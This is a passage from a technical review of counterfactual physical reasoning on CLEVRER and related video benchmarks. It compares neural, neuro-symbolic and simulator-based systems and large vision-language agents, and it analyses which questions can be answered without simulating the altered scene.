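| Aloe, CLEVRER | 96.0% | 54.0% | 26.9% |
| Aloe, CLEVRER then CLEVRER-Humans | 96.0% | 52.7% | 32.1% |
| CNN+LSTM, CLEVRER-Humans | – | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| People | – | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The models may have learned CLEVRER's rule and not human causal judgment, but these scores can't establish that, because the models often misinterpreted the questions. For example, the question parser used with NS-DR and VRDP had not been trained on phrases like "comes to a stop", and it translated "The red ball comes to a stop" into a search for a collision between the red object and itself.

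Training on the new questions didn't solve the problem, probably because there were only 1,076 training questions. Aloe's accuracy on these kept rising, reaching 70%, while its per-option accuracy on the test questions levelled off at about 54%. Training on CLEVRER first didn't help, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign that its causal labels differ from human ones. This is weak evidence, however, because every model scored so close to chance. A fairer test would take a model that already understands everyday descriptions of motion and compare its errors on pairs where people and CLEVRER's rule disagree with its errors on pairs where they agree.

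## How many CLEVRER counterfactuals need a simulation

Later systems more than doubled NS-DR's per-question score on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, from 42.2% to 90.7%. But a system can answer many of these questions from the observed video alone, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean it better predicts how objects would move in the altered run.

Four systems mark most of the progress. DCL comes from Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*, and VRDP from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*. Aloe is a network that answers from object features, and CRCG is the method that Ishay and colleagues built on top of earlier systems. These are the test-set results:

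| System | Where its answer comes from | Per option | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | Learned dynamics model, run from the start | 74.1% | 42.2% |
| DCL | Learned dynamics model, run from the start | 80.4% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | Object features and the question, with no simulator | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| VRDP | Physics engine fitted to the video | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| CRCG with VRDP and two added modules | Observed motion where possible, physics engine elsewhere | 96.6% | 90.7% |

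DCL differs from NS-DR mainly in how it learns visual concepts. NS-DR needed labels for colours, shapes, materials and collisions, while DCL learns these concepts from questions and their answers. DCL still uses PropNet to predict motion, and it simulates the counterfactual from the first three frames it samples.

DCL scored 82.0% per question on predictive questions, compared with 68.7% for NS-DR, but it beat NS-DR by only about four points on counterfactual questions. Giving DCL the missing labels raised its counterfactual score to just 46.9%, so recognition wasn't the main problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that some counterfactual questions need a model that predicts better over long periods.

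### Aloe: answering without a simulator

Aloe answers questions with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has no dynamics model or hand-written program. A separate network, MONet, learns without labels to split each frame into eight slots, most of which hold one object or nothing. Aloe samples 25 frames and describes each slot with 16 numbers. The transformer takes the slots from all the sampled frames, along with the words of the question and one answer option, and outputs the probability that the option is correct.

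Aloe learns from the correct answers to counterfactual questions and from a second training task, in which it fills in object descriptions that the researchers have hidden. It does not explicitly compute where the remaining objects would go.

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* includes tests of what happens when one part of the design changes:

| Version of Aloe | Counterfactual questions correct |
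|---|---|
| Full version | 75.6% |
| Without the hidden-object task | 68.7% |
| Combines objects within each frame, then compares whole frames | 55.1% |
| Uses a grid of image features instead of objects | 32.4% |
| Uses a plain network instead of a transformer | 9.9% |

The plain network does no better than random answers, even though it has more parameters. Object features also matter a lot, but TVQA+ scored low despite using them, so they aren't enough on their own. Directly relating an object in one frame to any object in any other frame seems to help by making it easier to follow each object through its collisions.

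The hidden-object task helped most when labelled data were scarce. With half the labelled data, it raised the counterfactual score from 13% to 37%. Hiding one object per frame worked best, although Aloe's developers had expected the network to learn more about dynamics if it had to predict objects several frames away from anything it could see. A network can often infer the hidden object from that object's position in neighbouring frames, so the task may teach it more about tracking objects than about physics.

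### VRDP: fitting a physics engine to the video

VRDP's physics engine contains hand-written laws of motion, and the system looks for the values that make a simulation match the video:

1. An object detector finds the objects, and VRDP converts their positions into a map of the table seen from above.
2. Using ten videos, it estimates the objects' size and resistance to motion, which are the same throughout CLEVRER.
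3. For each new video, it uses the frames before the first collisions to estimate each object's starting position, velocity and angle.
4. It holds those values fixed and estimates each object's mass and bounciness, first from 40 frames, then from 80 and finally from all 128.
5. For a counterfactual question, it deletes the object and reruns the engine from the start.

When object 1 hits object 2, the engine uses this formula for the change in object 2's speed along the line of contact:

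change in speed = (1 + r₁r₂) × m₁/(m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

Here r₁ and r₂ measure bounciness, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses. If both bounciness values are 1 and object 2 starts at rest, the formula matches the one in the earlier example of two colliding balls. VRDP follows Pearl's three steps closely. Its steps 3 and 4 are abduction, deleting the object is the action, and the rerun is the prediction.

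A simulator with the correct physical laws still predicts poorly if its values are badly fitted. When VRDP estimated all the values at once, it answered 49.6% of counterfactual questions correctly, not much more than DCL. Estimating the objects' motion before any collisions as a first step raised this to 74.1%, and adding frames gradually raised it to 84.3%. The first change accounted for about 70% of the total gain.

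It is less clear how much the masses matter. Melnik and colleagues classify CLEVRER as having no such hidden quantities, but Ding and colleagues state that each object has a different mass and bounciness. The fitting results don't settle this, since a bad estimate of mass would spoil a simulation even if all the true masses were equal. Running VRDP with the same mass for every object would be a simple check.

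VRDP's 84.3% score also depends on labels for object properties and a hand-written program executor like NS-DR's. It scored 80.7% without these and 75.7% with an object detector trained without labels, almost the same as Aloe.

The two systems differ much more on questions about a new kind of change. Ding and colleagues wrote 158 questions about what would happen if an object were heavier or lighter. They took models already trained on CLEVRER, trained them further on 25 videos with such questions, and tested them on 50 others. VRDP got 75.6% of the questions right and Aloe got 26.7%. With about 2.4 options per question, guessing would get roughly 20%.

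This comparison favours VRDP, which has a separate number for each object's mass. To make an object heavier, it multiplies that number by five, the same factor the researchers used to generate the correct answers. Aloe had to learn the effects of extra mass from very few examples. Still, the result illustrates an advantage of a simulator, which can handle a new change if someone alters one value. Aloe's ability to answer questions about removed objects hardly carried over to questions about heavier ones.

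### Questions that a description can answer

Aloe's developers noticed that some counterfactual questions don't require counterfactual reasoning. They wrote a program that used the correct record of each video to sort the questions:

- In about 47% of questions, the removed object never hit anything, so taking it away changes nothing else.
- In about 24%, the removed object did hit something, but the answers are the same as if the question had asked what happened in the video.
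- In the remaining 29% or so, describing the video gives at least one wrong answer.

(The last two figures follow from the developers' estimate that description is enough for 45% of the questions in which the removed object hit something.)

Together, these shares imply that a program with perfect perception could ignore the removal and still get about 71% of questions right. NS-DR and DCL, which did try to simulate the altered run, scored far lower. Aloe's 75.6% is less than five points above this baseline, so it is much less impressive than it looks beside the 10% that random answers get.

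Aloe scored 59.8% on the hard 29% of questions. Its developers describe this as significantly above chance, although they give no chance level for these questions. By definition, a model that only described the video would score zero on them, so Aloe must be taking some account of the object's removal. If its overall score was the same on the questions its developers sorted, it got about 82% of the easier ones right.

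But Aloe could account for the removal without working out any new motion. For example, it could learn to rule out every collision that the removed object had led to and keep the others. This rule requires following a chain of contacts, but not predicting how fast or in which direction anything would move. It fails when the removal causes a new collision, or when a collision it rules out would have happened anyway. The rule's score on the hard questions would be a better baseline than chance.

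The developers also looked at which objects most influenced Aloe's answers. One question was whether a brown object would hit a green one if a cyan cylinder were removed. Part of the network focused on the brown and green objects, then switched to the cylinder when it seemed about to hit them. This pattern suggests that Aloe finds the relevant objects, but is as consistent with the contact-tracing rule as with a simulation.

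### How CRCG reuses observed motion

CRCG ("counterfactual reasoning using a causal graph") keeps each object's observed motion until removing another object could have affected it, and simulates only from that point on. Ishay and colleagues illustrate this with the five-object example from the previous section, where the question is what would happen if blue were removed. In the observed video, cyan hits green at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. Orange has no detected collisions.

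CRCG first builds a graph with a point for each object at each of the three collision times. Links run forward in time between points for the same object, and in both directions between two objects that collide. Removing blue affects everything that can be reached from it along these links, including green from frame 55 onwards. Cyan isn't affected, because green hit it before blue touched green. Purple isn't affected either.

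CRCG then goes through the scene frame by frame. Purple and cyan follow their observed paths and collide at frame 100, as they did in the video. Green follows its observed path until frame 55, when the simulator takes over. With blue out of the way, green carries on and hits orange at frame 90. Orange also follows its observed path, but the simulator takes over its motion once a simulated object hits it. In this example, simulating everything from the first frame missed both collisions.

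The simulator also takes over any remaining objects when the video ends, because the questions cover a short period afterwards. Ishay and colleagues simulate up to frame 185, 58 frames past the end.

This procedure needs a simulator that can start partway through a scene. For systems like NS-DR, where they only had the final predictions, the researchers used a simpler rule for each answer option:

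- The collision happens if it happened in the video and the removal had not affected either object by then.
- It doesn't happen if it involves the removed object.
- It also doesn't happen if the two objects never collided in the video and the removal affects neither of them.
- In all other cases, the original system's prediction stands.

The rule gave an answer for 20,558 of the 33,051 validation options (62%), and 95.1% of those answers were correct, compared with 75.3% for NS-DR. Applying the rule and tossing a coin for the other 38% would get about 78% of all options right, more than NS-DR got with its dynamics model.

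The rule can fail because it ignores new collisions. In another of the researchers' examples, purple hits cyan in the video, and the question removes blue. Neither purple nor cyan has any link to blue, so the rule predicts they will still collide. But blue deflects green in the video. Without blue, green hits cyan first and knocks it out of purple's way. The frame-by-frame version can handle this case because it starts simulating cyan as soon as green hits it.

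Such failures seem to be rare. With VRDP's more accurate perception, the rule was correct on 97.4% of the options it settled, and some of the remaining errors probably came from perception.

The validation results show how much each addition helped:

| System | Per option | Per question |
|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 74.0% | 41.6% |
| NS-DR with the rule | 86.2% | 64.6% |
| NS-DR with the rule and better tracking | 89.0% | 70.8% |
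| NS-DR with the rule, better tracking and a simple simulator | 91.5% | 75.4% |
| VRDP | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| VRDP with the rule | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| VRDP with frame-by-frame CRCG | 96.2% | 88.1% |

The rule alone raised NS-DR's per-question score by 23 points without improving its physics. The better tracking smooths the objects' paths and fills gaps where one object hides another. The simple simulator moves objects in straight lines, slows them by friction and records a collision when two come close enough. With these additions, NS-DR roughly matched Aloe.

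One of the published figures needs an explanation. A main test-set table gives 90.7% per option for NS-DR with the rule, whereas the validation figures imply about 86%. The paper doesn't mention the difference. However, a fuller table gives 90.73% per option and 78.31% per question for the version with better tracking and the simple simulator. The first table has the same two figures, rounded, so its label almost certainly leaves out the two additions. (The 90.7% at the start of this section is a different result, the per-question score of the VRDP version.)

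### Is reusing observed motion a shortcut?

There is a good case that CRCG reasons correctly. In CLEVRER, objects affect each other only by touching. If no chain of contacts connects the blue object to the purple one, the purple object moves the same way with or without the blue one. Its observed path is therefore also its counterfactual path, and replacing it with a simulated path can only add errors. Pearl's procedure implies the same thing, because changing one equation doesn't affect any quantity that doesn't depend on it.

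It is arguably a shortcut because a model can reach the same answers without checking what the removal affects. CRCG checks this explicitly, using a definition of "affected" that its designers wrote. A trained network might check it too, or might just output what happened in the video, and for most questions the score is the same either way.

Reusing observed motion is a shortcut unless a system first establishes that removing the object doesn't affect that motion, in which case it is sound reasoning. Pairs of questions about the same collision could distinguish the two. One question would remove an object that led to the collision, and the other would remove an object that had nothing to do with it. The pairs would be chosen so that the two correct answers differ. A model that ignored the removal would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong in every pair.

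Even a model that passed this test might be poor at predicting motion. It could find which objects a removal affects by tracing contacts, but it would need physics to predict where they go instead. The options that CRCG's rule can't settle are a better test of that prediction. VRDP got 94.1% of them right, and its overall accuracy implies that it got about 95.0% of the others right. VRDP is therefore nearly as accurate when the removal may have changed the motion as when it hasn't, which is stronger evidence of a working physical model than its total score. However, VRDP's designers supplied the laws in that model, and VRDP learned only the values to put into them.

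Some of these options don't require a detailed simulation either. NS-DR's accuracy on the unsettled options rose from 72% to about 83% with better tracking and the straight-line simulator. Many of them may depend only on whether an object that is no longer deflected hits something else.

### Causal-JEPA: learning from hidden objects

Like Aloe, the more recent *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) hides objects during training. It hides an object's features in every frame of a short clip except the first, which identifies the object. The network can't interpolate the object's position from neighbouring frames, because the object is hidden there too, so it has to infer the missing features from the other objects. For example, if a cube suddenly changes direction, that is a clue that the hidden sphere hit it. The network also has to predict the frames that follow.

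The trained network extends each 128-frame CLEVRER video to 160 frames, and Aloe then trains on the resulting object features to answer the questions. Because the network only continues the observed scene and never simulates it with an object removed, Aloe has to infer the effect of the removal.

Nam and colleagues tested two ways of extracting object features, VideoSAUR and SAVi, both with seven slots per frame. They used the validation set because the server that scores test answers was unavailable. The table gives per-question accuracy on counterfactual questions, with up to the stated number of slots hidden during training:

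| Slots hidden | VideoSAUR | SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

Hiding objects can help, but the best number to hide differs between the SAVi and VideoSAUR versions, and hiding too many made the SAVi version worse than hiding none. The best SAVi result was higher than the results of two other object-based predictors that used the same features, SlotFormer (47.3%) and OCVP-Seq (56.1%). Even the best VideoSAUR result was below the 75.6% that the original Aloe scored on the test set.

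Counterfactual scores rose more than scores on other questions, which Nam and colleagues interpret as a direct improvement in counterfactual reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. With VideoSAUR, per-question accuracy rose by 21 points on counterfactual questions and 12 on predictive ones, but the gains in per-option accuracy were much closer, at 9 and 7 points. The best score is also slightly below the approximately 71% that a perfect description of the video would get. Better features could therefore have produced much of the gain by making it easier to tell what happened. Scoring the easy and hard questions separately would show whether they did.

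It also isn't clear that the hidden pieces need to be whole objects. Hiding random pieces of the feature data instead gave 68.9%, and hiding continuous stretches gave 69.8%, both with the same amount hidden as in the 68.8% result. Nam and colleagues prefer to hide whole objects because the other methods gave less consistent improvements. They use "causal" to describe predictions from past to future that still hold when objects are hidden, and they don't claim that the network identifies true causes.

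## General models and simulator-building agents on CLEVRER

General vision-language models are not specially prepared for CLEVRER, and most do badly when they answer its counterfactual questions directly. They do much better when they can build a simulation of the video and run it without the object named in the question.

Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 validation videos with 4,280 explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions. PhysMind and ATW ("Asking the World") are agents in which a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, calls other programs as tools and uses their output. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

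| System | Input | Counterfactual, per option | Counterfactual, per question | Predictive, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 50.0 | 9.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Text only | 50.1 | 10.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 frames | 56.5 | 15.6 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video | 58.4 | 16.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8 frames | 61.8 | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 8 frames | 58.7 | 24.3 | 63.6 |
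| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 63.5 | 25.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 frames | 76.7 | 51.3 | 85.7 |
| PhysMind | Video | 88.1 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| ATW | Video | 90.3 | 75.2 | 88.6 |

Giving Gemini 3 Flash the video raised its counterfactual score by less than seven points. VideoAgent and STAR, two agents with vision tools but no simulator, both scored 7.6%, slightly worse than chance.

The best trained system reached 90.7% on the test set, but that result is separate from the figures in this table. The GPT models were given only eight frames from each five-second video, which can easily miss a collision. Stronger general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so the table doesn't show how well direct answering works now.

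GPT-5.5 scored about 20 points below the roughly 71% that a perfect description of the video would earn if it ignored the removal. If that estimate holds for these videos, then for at least a fifth of all the questions, an accurate account of what happened would have given the right answer but GPT-5.5 did not. Many of its errors therefore need not be failures to imagine new motion.

### Format and wording

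How researchers ask the questions can change the scores a lot. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) gave models 16 frames and asked for a yes or no on one option at a time. The small video model VideoThinker-R1 got 84.8% of counterfactual options right in their test, but 53.7% in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without training on CLEVRER, got 71.2% in the yes-or-no test, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table above. The two studies used different samples of questions as well as different prompts, but sampling is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. Some low scores in the table may reflect trouble with the answer format.

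The agents' tools also prevent them from misreading CLEVRER's ambiguous phrase "if the cylinder is removed", which is supposed to mean that the cylinder was never there. A model that answers directly can make this mistake. The removal tool in *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works only from the object's first frame, and ATW's tool for rigid objects also removes the object from the start.

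PhysMind's instructions mention CLEVRER by name and explain how to use event times and shared objects to decide whether one collision is responsible for another. PhysMind needs no training on the benchmark, but its designers tailored it to the questions.

### What models use from the video

Removing an object can change which collision happens next, so a model that works out the altered run needs to follow the order of events. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested this by shuffling the frames. They used 105 counterfactual questions with exactly one right option out of four, and compared Qwen3-VL-8B before and after training that rewarded correct answers to CLEVRER questions:

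| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Eight frames in order | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| The same frames, shuffled | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| No frames | 17.1% | 27.6% |

Before training, the model got three more questions right with shuffled frames than with ordered ones. That difference is too small to mean much, but nothing suggests that the order helped. Shuffling doesn't remove all information about time, since a model might infer the order from the objects' positions. It might also just pick objects that look close together.

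Training improved the score more without the video than with it, so some of the improvement must come from learning the answer format or which answers are likely. The pattern varies between models. Gemma 3 12B gained 22.9 points with ordered frames and only 5.7 without any frames, so most of its improvement depended on the images.

Timing is another weakness. In *DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026), models watched the start of a CLEVRER-style scene and picked the correct later frame from four candidates. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64.7% of the time when asked for the frame just after the next collision, but only 27.3% when asked for the scene one or two seconds later. No other model did better on the timed questions, while people got 83.3% in a small study. Whether two objects collide in a counterfactual also depends on timing, because objects whose paths cross will miss each other if one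 arrives too early.

### Whether other skills predict counterfactual success

If a model answers counterfactual questions by understanding the scene, it should answer them best for videos that it perceives and predicts well. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, looked for this connection in six models. They grouped CLEVRER videos by whether a model got the counterfactual question fully right, half right or wrong, then checked its answers to other questions about the same videos.

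Descriptive accuracy was nearly unrelated to counterfactual success. GPT-4o scored 59.1% on descriptive questions where its counterfactual answer was right and 54.1% where it was wrong, and the other five models' scores differed by less than two points. Predictive accuracy varied more:

| Model | Predictive accuracy, counterfactual wrong | Half right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-4B | 14.5% | 22.7% | 55.6% |
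| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 52.9% | 61.1% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 42.5% | 37.2% | 52.9% |
| o1 | 62.2% | 81.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42.6% | 28.6% | 27.3% |

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that perception and prediction don't reliably carry over to counterfactual reasoning, and that models often succeed through shortcuts. The lack of a steady trend across models supports the first conclusion. But Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL do show a strong connection between prediction and counterfactual reasoning, and some of the groups may be very small (37.5% would be three right answers out of eight).

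Lucky guesses could also hide a real connection. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 15.6% and random answers scored 9.8%. If GPT-4o could answer some questions and guessed the rest at random, more than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Sorting videos by whether it answered correctly wouldn't separate the scenes it interpreted correctly from the ones it didn't.

The six general models in the first table rank in nearly the same order on predictive and counterfactual questions, with GPT-5.5 first and GPT-4o last on both. Prediction scores therefore seem to be a decent guide to which model will do better on counterfactuals, though not to which videos a weak model will get right.

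### Whether models use the evidence they cite

Some video models write out their reasoning and cite part of the image as the basis for each step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested whether the answers depend on those parts. They trained models with two to three billion parameters to write reasoning steps, each with a time span and a box around an object. They blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For comparison, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

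On CLEVRER, hiding the cited boxes overturned 9.7% of correct answers, while hiding the other boxes overturned 4.5%. On counterfactual questions alone, the difference ranged from 2.6 to 5.4 percentage points across five models. So the cited boxes matter more than the others, but most correct answers stayed correct without them.

One reason is that a box hides an object only briefly. Hiding the decisive objects throughout the video made 56.3% of correct answers wrong, compared with 6.7% when equally large areas elsewhere were hidden, so the models do use those objects.

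On NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos, hiding the cited boxes changed 2.3% of correct answers, and hiding other boxes changed 2.1%. The cited boxes usually contained the right person or object, so a citation can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

These results don't show that the written reasoning produces the answer, because models trained to answer without written steps were about as sensitive to the loss of the relevant evidence on CLEVRER as models that wrote out their reasoning. The answer-only models were also more accurate. One trained on a mix of both datasets got 84.8% of counterfactual options right, while its counterpart with written steps got 76.3%.

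For counterfactual questions, the training examples also leave out the most important step, which is working out how the remaining objects would move after one is removed. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy generated the steps from CLEVRER's records of the observed run, which don't include the altered run. The examples therefore identify objects and observed events, then go straight to the correct answer. Even if a model relied on everything it cited, that would only show that it used the right observations.

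### How ATW answers a question

ATW does calculate how the remaining objects would move. It works in six steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash watches the video, reads the questions and lists the objects that matter. It also chooses a kind of physics for each one, such as rigid or soft.
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the objects and follows them through the video. Gemini checks the outlines and can ask for new ones if an object is missing.
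3. Other vision models estimate the objects' 3D shapes and their positions over time.
4. A search procedure adjusts the simulator's settings, such as starting speeds and friction, until the simulated paths match the observed ones. If they still don't match, Gemini can revise an earlier choice, for example by replacing a rigid object with a soft one.
5. For a counterfactual question, ATW deletes the object and reruns the simulation from the start with the fitted settings.
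6. ATW retrieves the collisions from this run, and Gemini uses them to judge each answer option.

The first four steps are a form of abduction, and the fifth covers action and prediction. VRDP also fitted a physics engine to each video, but it was built around CLEVRER. ATW combines general-purpose tools and can also simulate cloth, ropes and fluids.

The search in step 4 is the cross-entropy method. It tries many random combinations of settings, keeps those whose simulated paths fit best, and draws the next batch from around them. The centre of the next batch is

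new centre = α × old centre + (1 − α) × average of the best combinations

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the search moves. If the old centre for friction is 0.30, the best combinations average 0.20 and α is 0.5, the next batch centres on 0.25. The search fits a short part of the video first, then gradually includes more of it, so that errors in the early motion don't spoil the later collisions.

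PhysMind, an earlier agent by an overlapping group of researchers, builds one simulation per video before reading any questions. It uses exact formulas for motion between collisions. An object with initial speed v and friction coefficient μ moves in a straight line, covers a distance of vt − ½μgt² in time t, and stops after time v/(μg). The fitting procedure estimates friction, bounciness and the ratios of the objects' masses.

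PhysMind estimates only mass ratios because doubling every mass would leave the motion unchanged. For the same reason, a video can't show which of two objects is heavier if no earlier collisions connect them, directly or through other objects. This matters for a counterfactual in which removing another object makes the two collide. PhysMind then uses values from similar-looking objects, much as the Physics 101 network estimated mass from appearance.

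### Why simulation helps so much

Zeng and colleagues tested simpler versions of ATW on 100 videos. When Gemini received the outlines, tracks and shapes but had no simulator, it answered 9.7% of counterfactual questions correctly. With a simulation built once and never revised, it answered 70.8% correctly. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with PhysMind. When it had the objects' paths but couldn't run the simulation, its counterfactual score fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its predictive score hardly changed.

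The researchers take this as evidence that execution matters more than perception. That is probably right, but the comparison may exaggerate the difficulty of predicting an altered run, since repeating the observed collisions would score about 71%. Gemini scored at chance with the tracking data, so it apparently couldn't, or didn't, turn those data into a reliable list of collisions. Giving it such a list, without a simulator, would show how much of the 61-point improvement comes from simulating the removal.

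A simulator is also of little use until its settings are accurate. Zeng and colleagues kept ATW's simulator the same and changed only the way they chose the settings:

| Settings | Median path error | Counterfactual, per option | Counterfactual, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 29.2 cm | 50.2% | 1.1% |
| Random search | 3.5 cm | 69.2% | 27.0% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.8 cm | 91.2% | 75.1% |

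With the default settings, ATW scored almost exactly what Yi and colleagues got by always giving the most frequent answer. This is probably because objects in the badly fitted simulation rarely hit each other, so ATW gave every option in a question the same answer. Random search used the same number of simulations as the cross-entropy method but scored 48 points lower because its path errors were larger.

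The same fitting method doesn't suit every simulator. PhysMind scored 71.9% on 100 videos with its own tracking and fitting, but its formulas scored 33.5% when Zeng and colleagues fitted them with the cross-entropy method. PhysMind did badly when Yang and colleagues replaced its formulas with a step-by-step simulation, yet ATW's simulator also moves in steps. How well a simulator is fitted seems to matter more than whether it uses steps or formulas.

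Yang and colleagues traced all 117 errors that PhysMind made on its 100 test videos, including errors on explanatory and predictive questions:

| Earliest visible problem | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong outlines, shapes or positions | 32% |
| Badly fitted motion, such as a wrong collision time | 28% |
| Small path errors that grow over time | 20% |
| Objects visible only briefly or near the edge | 13% |
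| Other | 8% |

Few of PhysMind's errors occurred after it had built a correct simulation. CRCG's method might prevent some of the others, because it keeps the observed path of every object that the removal can't affect. PhysMind and ATW both replay the whole scene, so they can introduce errors into motion that the video already shows.

PhysMind is also fairly cheap to run. Its Gemini calls cost about 1.7 cents per question, while GPT-5.5 cost about six times as much. These figures cover only the language model charges, not the computing power PhysMind needs for its vision tools.

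### A test with real billiard balls

Zeng and colleagues also filmed 20 billiards scenes and asked one four-option question about each, such as what would happen without a particular ball. ATW got 17 questions fully right, GPT-5.5 got 7 and Gemini 3 Flash got 4. Because there were only 20 questions, ATW's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 97%, but its lead is too large to be explained by chance.

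The weak point is the answer key, because there was no altered run to check against. Instead, people watched recordings from several angles and judged what would have happened. The researchers kept only the questions that people could answer with high confidence. This makes the answers more trustworthy but probably also makes the test easier, since a long chain of new collisions would be hard to judge by eye. ATW's score shows that its tools can handle real footage, but it is little evidence of how well they handle counterfactuals too complicated for people to judge.

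### Fluids, ropes and soft balls

CLEVRER's hard objects on a flat table are an easy case for a simulator. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ContPhy*, made a benchmark with four kinds of scene:

- Liquids of different densities flow past fixed sticks into containers.
- Two cloths slide over hidden objects.
- Ropes and pulleys connect loads of different masses.
- Soft balls bounce, deform and sometimes fall into pits.

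The dataset has 2,000 simulated videos and 6,500 questions, about 20% of them counterfactual. One asks whether most of the orange liquid would reach the cyan container if the red stick were missing. The answers come from rerunning the simulations under different conditions. The cloth scenes have no counterfactual questions, so the counterfactual scores cover only liquids, ropes and soft balls.

Zeng and colleagues tested models on 1,950 of the questions:

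| System | Counterfactual | Predictive | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 12.9% | 31.5% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text only | 23.2% | 41.3% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.2% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| ATW | 63.0% | 62.2% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.5 beat ATW by 6.5 points on counterfactual questions, although it was given only eight frames and had no simulator. Gemini 3 Flash scored the same with and without the video, ten points above chance, so some of the answers can be inferred from the text alone. It would therefore be useful to know how GPT-5.5 scores without the video.

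The fitting results suggest another reason why a simulator helps less on ContPhy. On 100 ContPhy videos, ATW's simulator answered 56.2% of counterfactual questions correctly with default settings and 63.0% with fitted settings. On CLEVRER, the same change raised the score from 1.1% to 75.1%. Many ContPhy counterfactuals may therefore depend mostly on the layout of the scene. For example, if a stick is diverting a stream of liquid, a model might be able to tell from a single picture where the liquid would go if the stick were removed, even without knowing the liquid's density or exact speed.

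ContPhy varies hidden properties such as density and elasticity, but a good counterfactual score on it doesn't necessarily show that a system inferred them. Fitting did raise ATW's score on questions directly about these properties, from 70.4% to 80.0%. On Physion++, where outcomes do depend on hidden properties, PhysMind scored only slightly above chance.

### Understanding or delegation?

When ATW answers a CLEVRER question correctly, most of the physics comes from outside its language model, Gemini. Engineers wrote the laws of motion and the operation that removes an object, and a search procedure found the simulator's settings. Gemini chose the tools, identified the object the question referred to and interpreted the result.

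Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen3-VL-235B lowered ATW's overall score on the 100 CLEVRER videos from 82.3% to 76.3%, a small change compared with the effect of bad simulator settings. ATW's 75.2% on counterfactual questions is therefore poor evidence that Gemini has learned how collisions work. GPT-5.5's 51.3% is better evidence of what a trained model can do on its own, although some of the questions may be answerable from a description of the video alone.

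There is still a reasonable case for crediting the whole system with causal reasoning, because it carries out all three of Pearl's steps. A physicist doesn't understand less physics for using a simulator. And if Gerstenberg's account is right, people also answer such questions by running a simulation in their heads.

But a physicist can also recognize when a simulator is the wrong one, which ATW can do only to a limited extent. It can detect that the simulated motion doesn't fit and choose another kind of material. Allowing it to revise its simulation and run further checks raised its overall score by 6.9 points on CLEVRER and 8.9 on ContPhy. PhysMind is much more restricted. The only change its tools allow is removing an object, so it can't simulate a heavier sphere even though it has estimated how the masses compare.

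A better test of understanding would use a scene that the simulator can't reproduce without modification, such as one where objects attract each other without touching. An agent that relies on the simulator for all the physics would pick the closest available settings and answer from an inaccurate simulation. An agent that understands the physics better would notice that the paths bend before any contact, add the missing force, and check that the new simulation matches the scene before removing an object to answer the counterfactual question.

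## CRAFT, ComPhy and CRIPP-VQA: other kinds of change

CLEVRER's counterfactual questions only remove an object. CRAFT also removes objects, but its questions are about whether one object caused, enabled or prevented what happened to another. ComPhy changes an object's mass or charge, and CRIPP-VQA removes, replaces or adds objects.

These changes require different information. In the earlier example of two colliding balls, a 1 kg ball moving at 2 m/s hits a resting ball, which leaves at 1 m/s. The frames before the collision show that the first ball would have rolled on at 2 m/s without the resting ball. If the resting ball had been three times as heavy, it would have left at 0.4 m/s, but to work this out a model must first infer from the collision that its actual mass is 3 kg. If a different ball had been in its place, the video might contain no evidence of that ball's mass.

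| Change | What a model has to work out | Does the observed run help? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | How the others move without it | Yes, objects that it never affected move as before |
| Change its mass | Its new mass and the masses of whatever it hits | Yes, up to its first collision, and collisions give evidence of mass |
| Change its charge | Which other objects attract or repel it | Less, because the forces can act from the first frame |
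| Replace it | The shape, mass and friction of the new object | Only if similar objects appear in the video |
| Add an object | The same, and whose path the new object blocks | Yes, until something reaches the new object |

CRCG's method of reusing observed motion therefore suits changing an object's mass nearly as well as removing an object. It is much less suited to changing an object's charge, because charged objects affect each other without touching.

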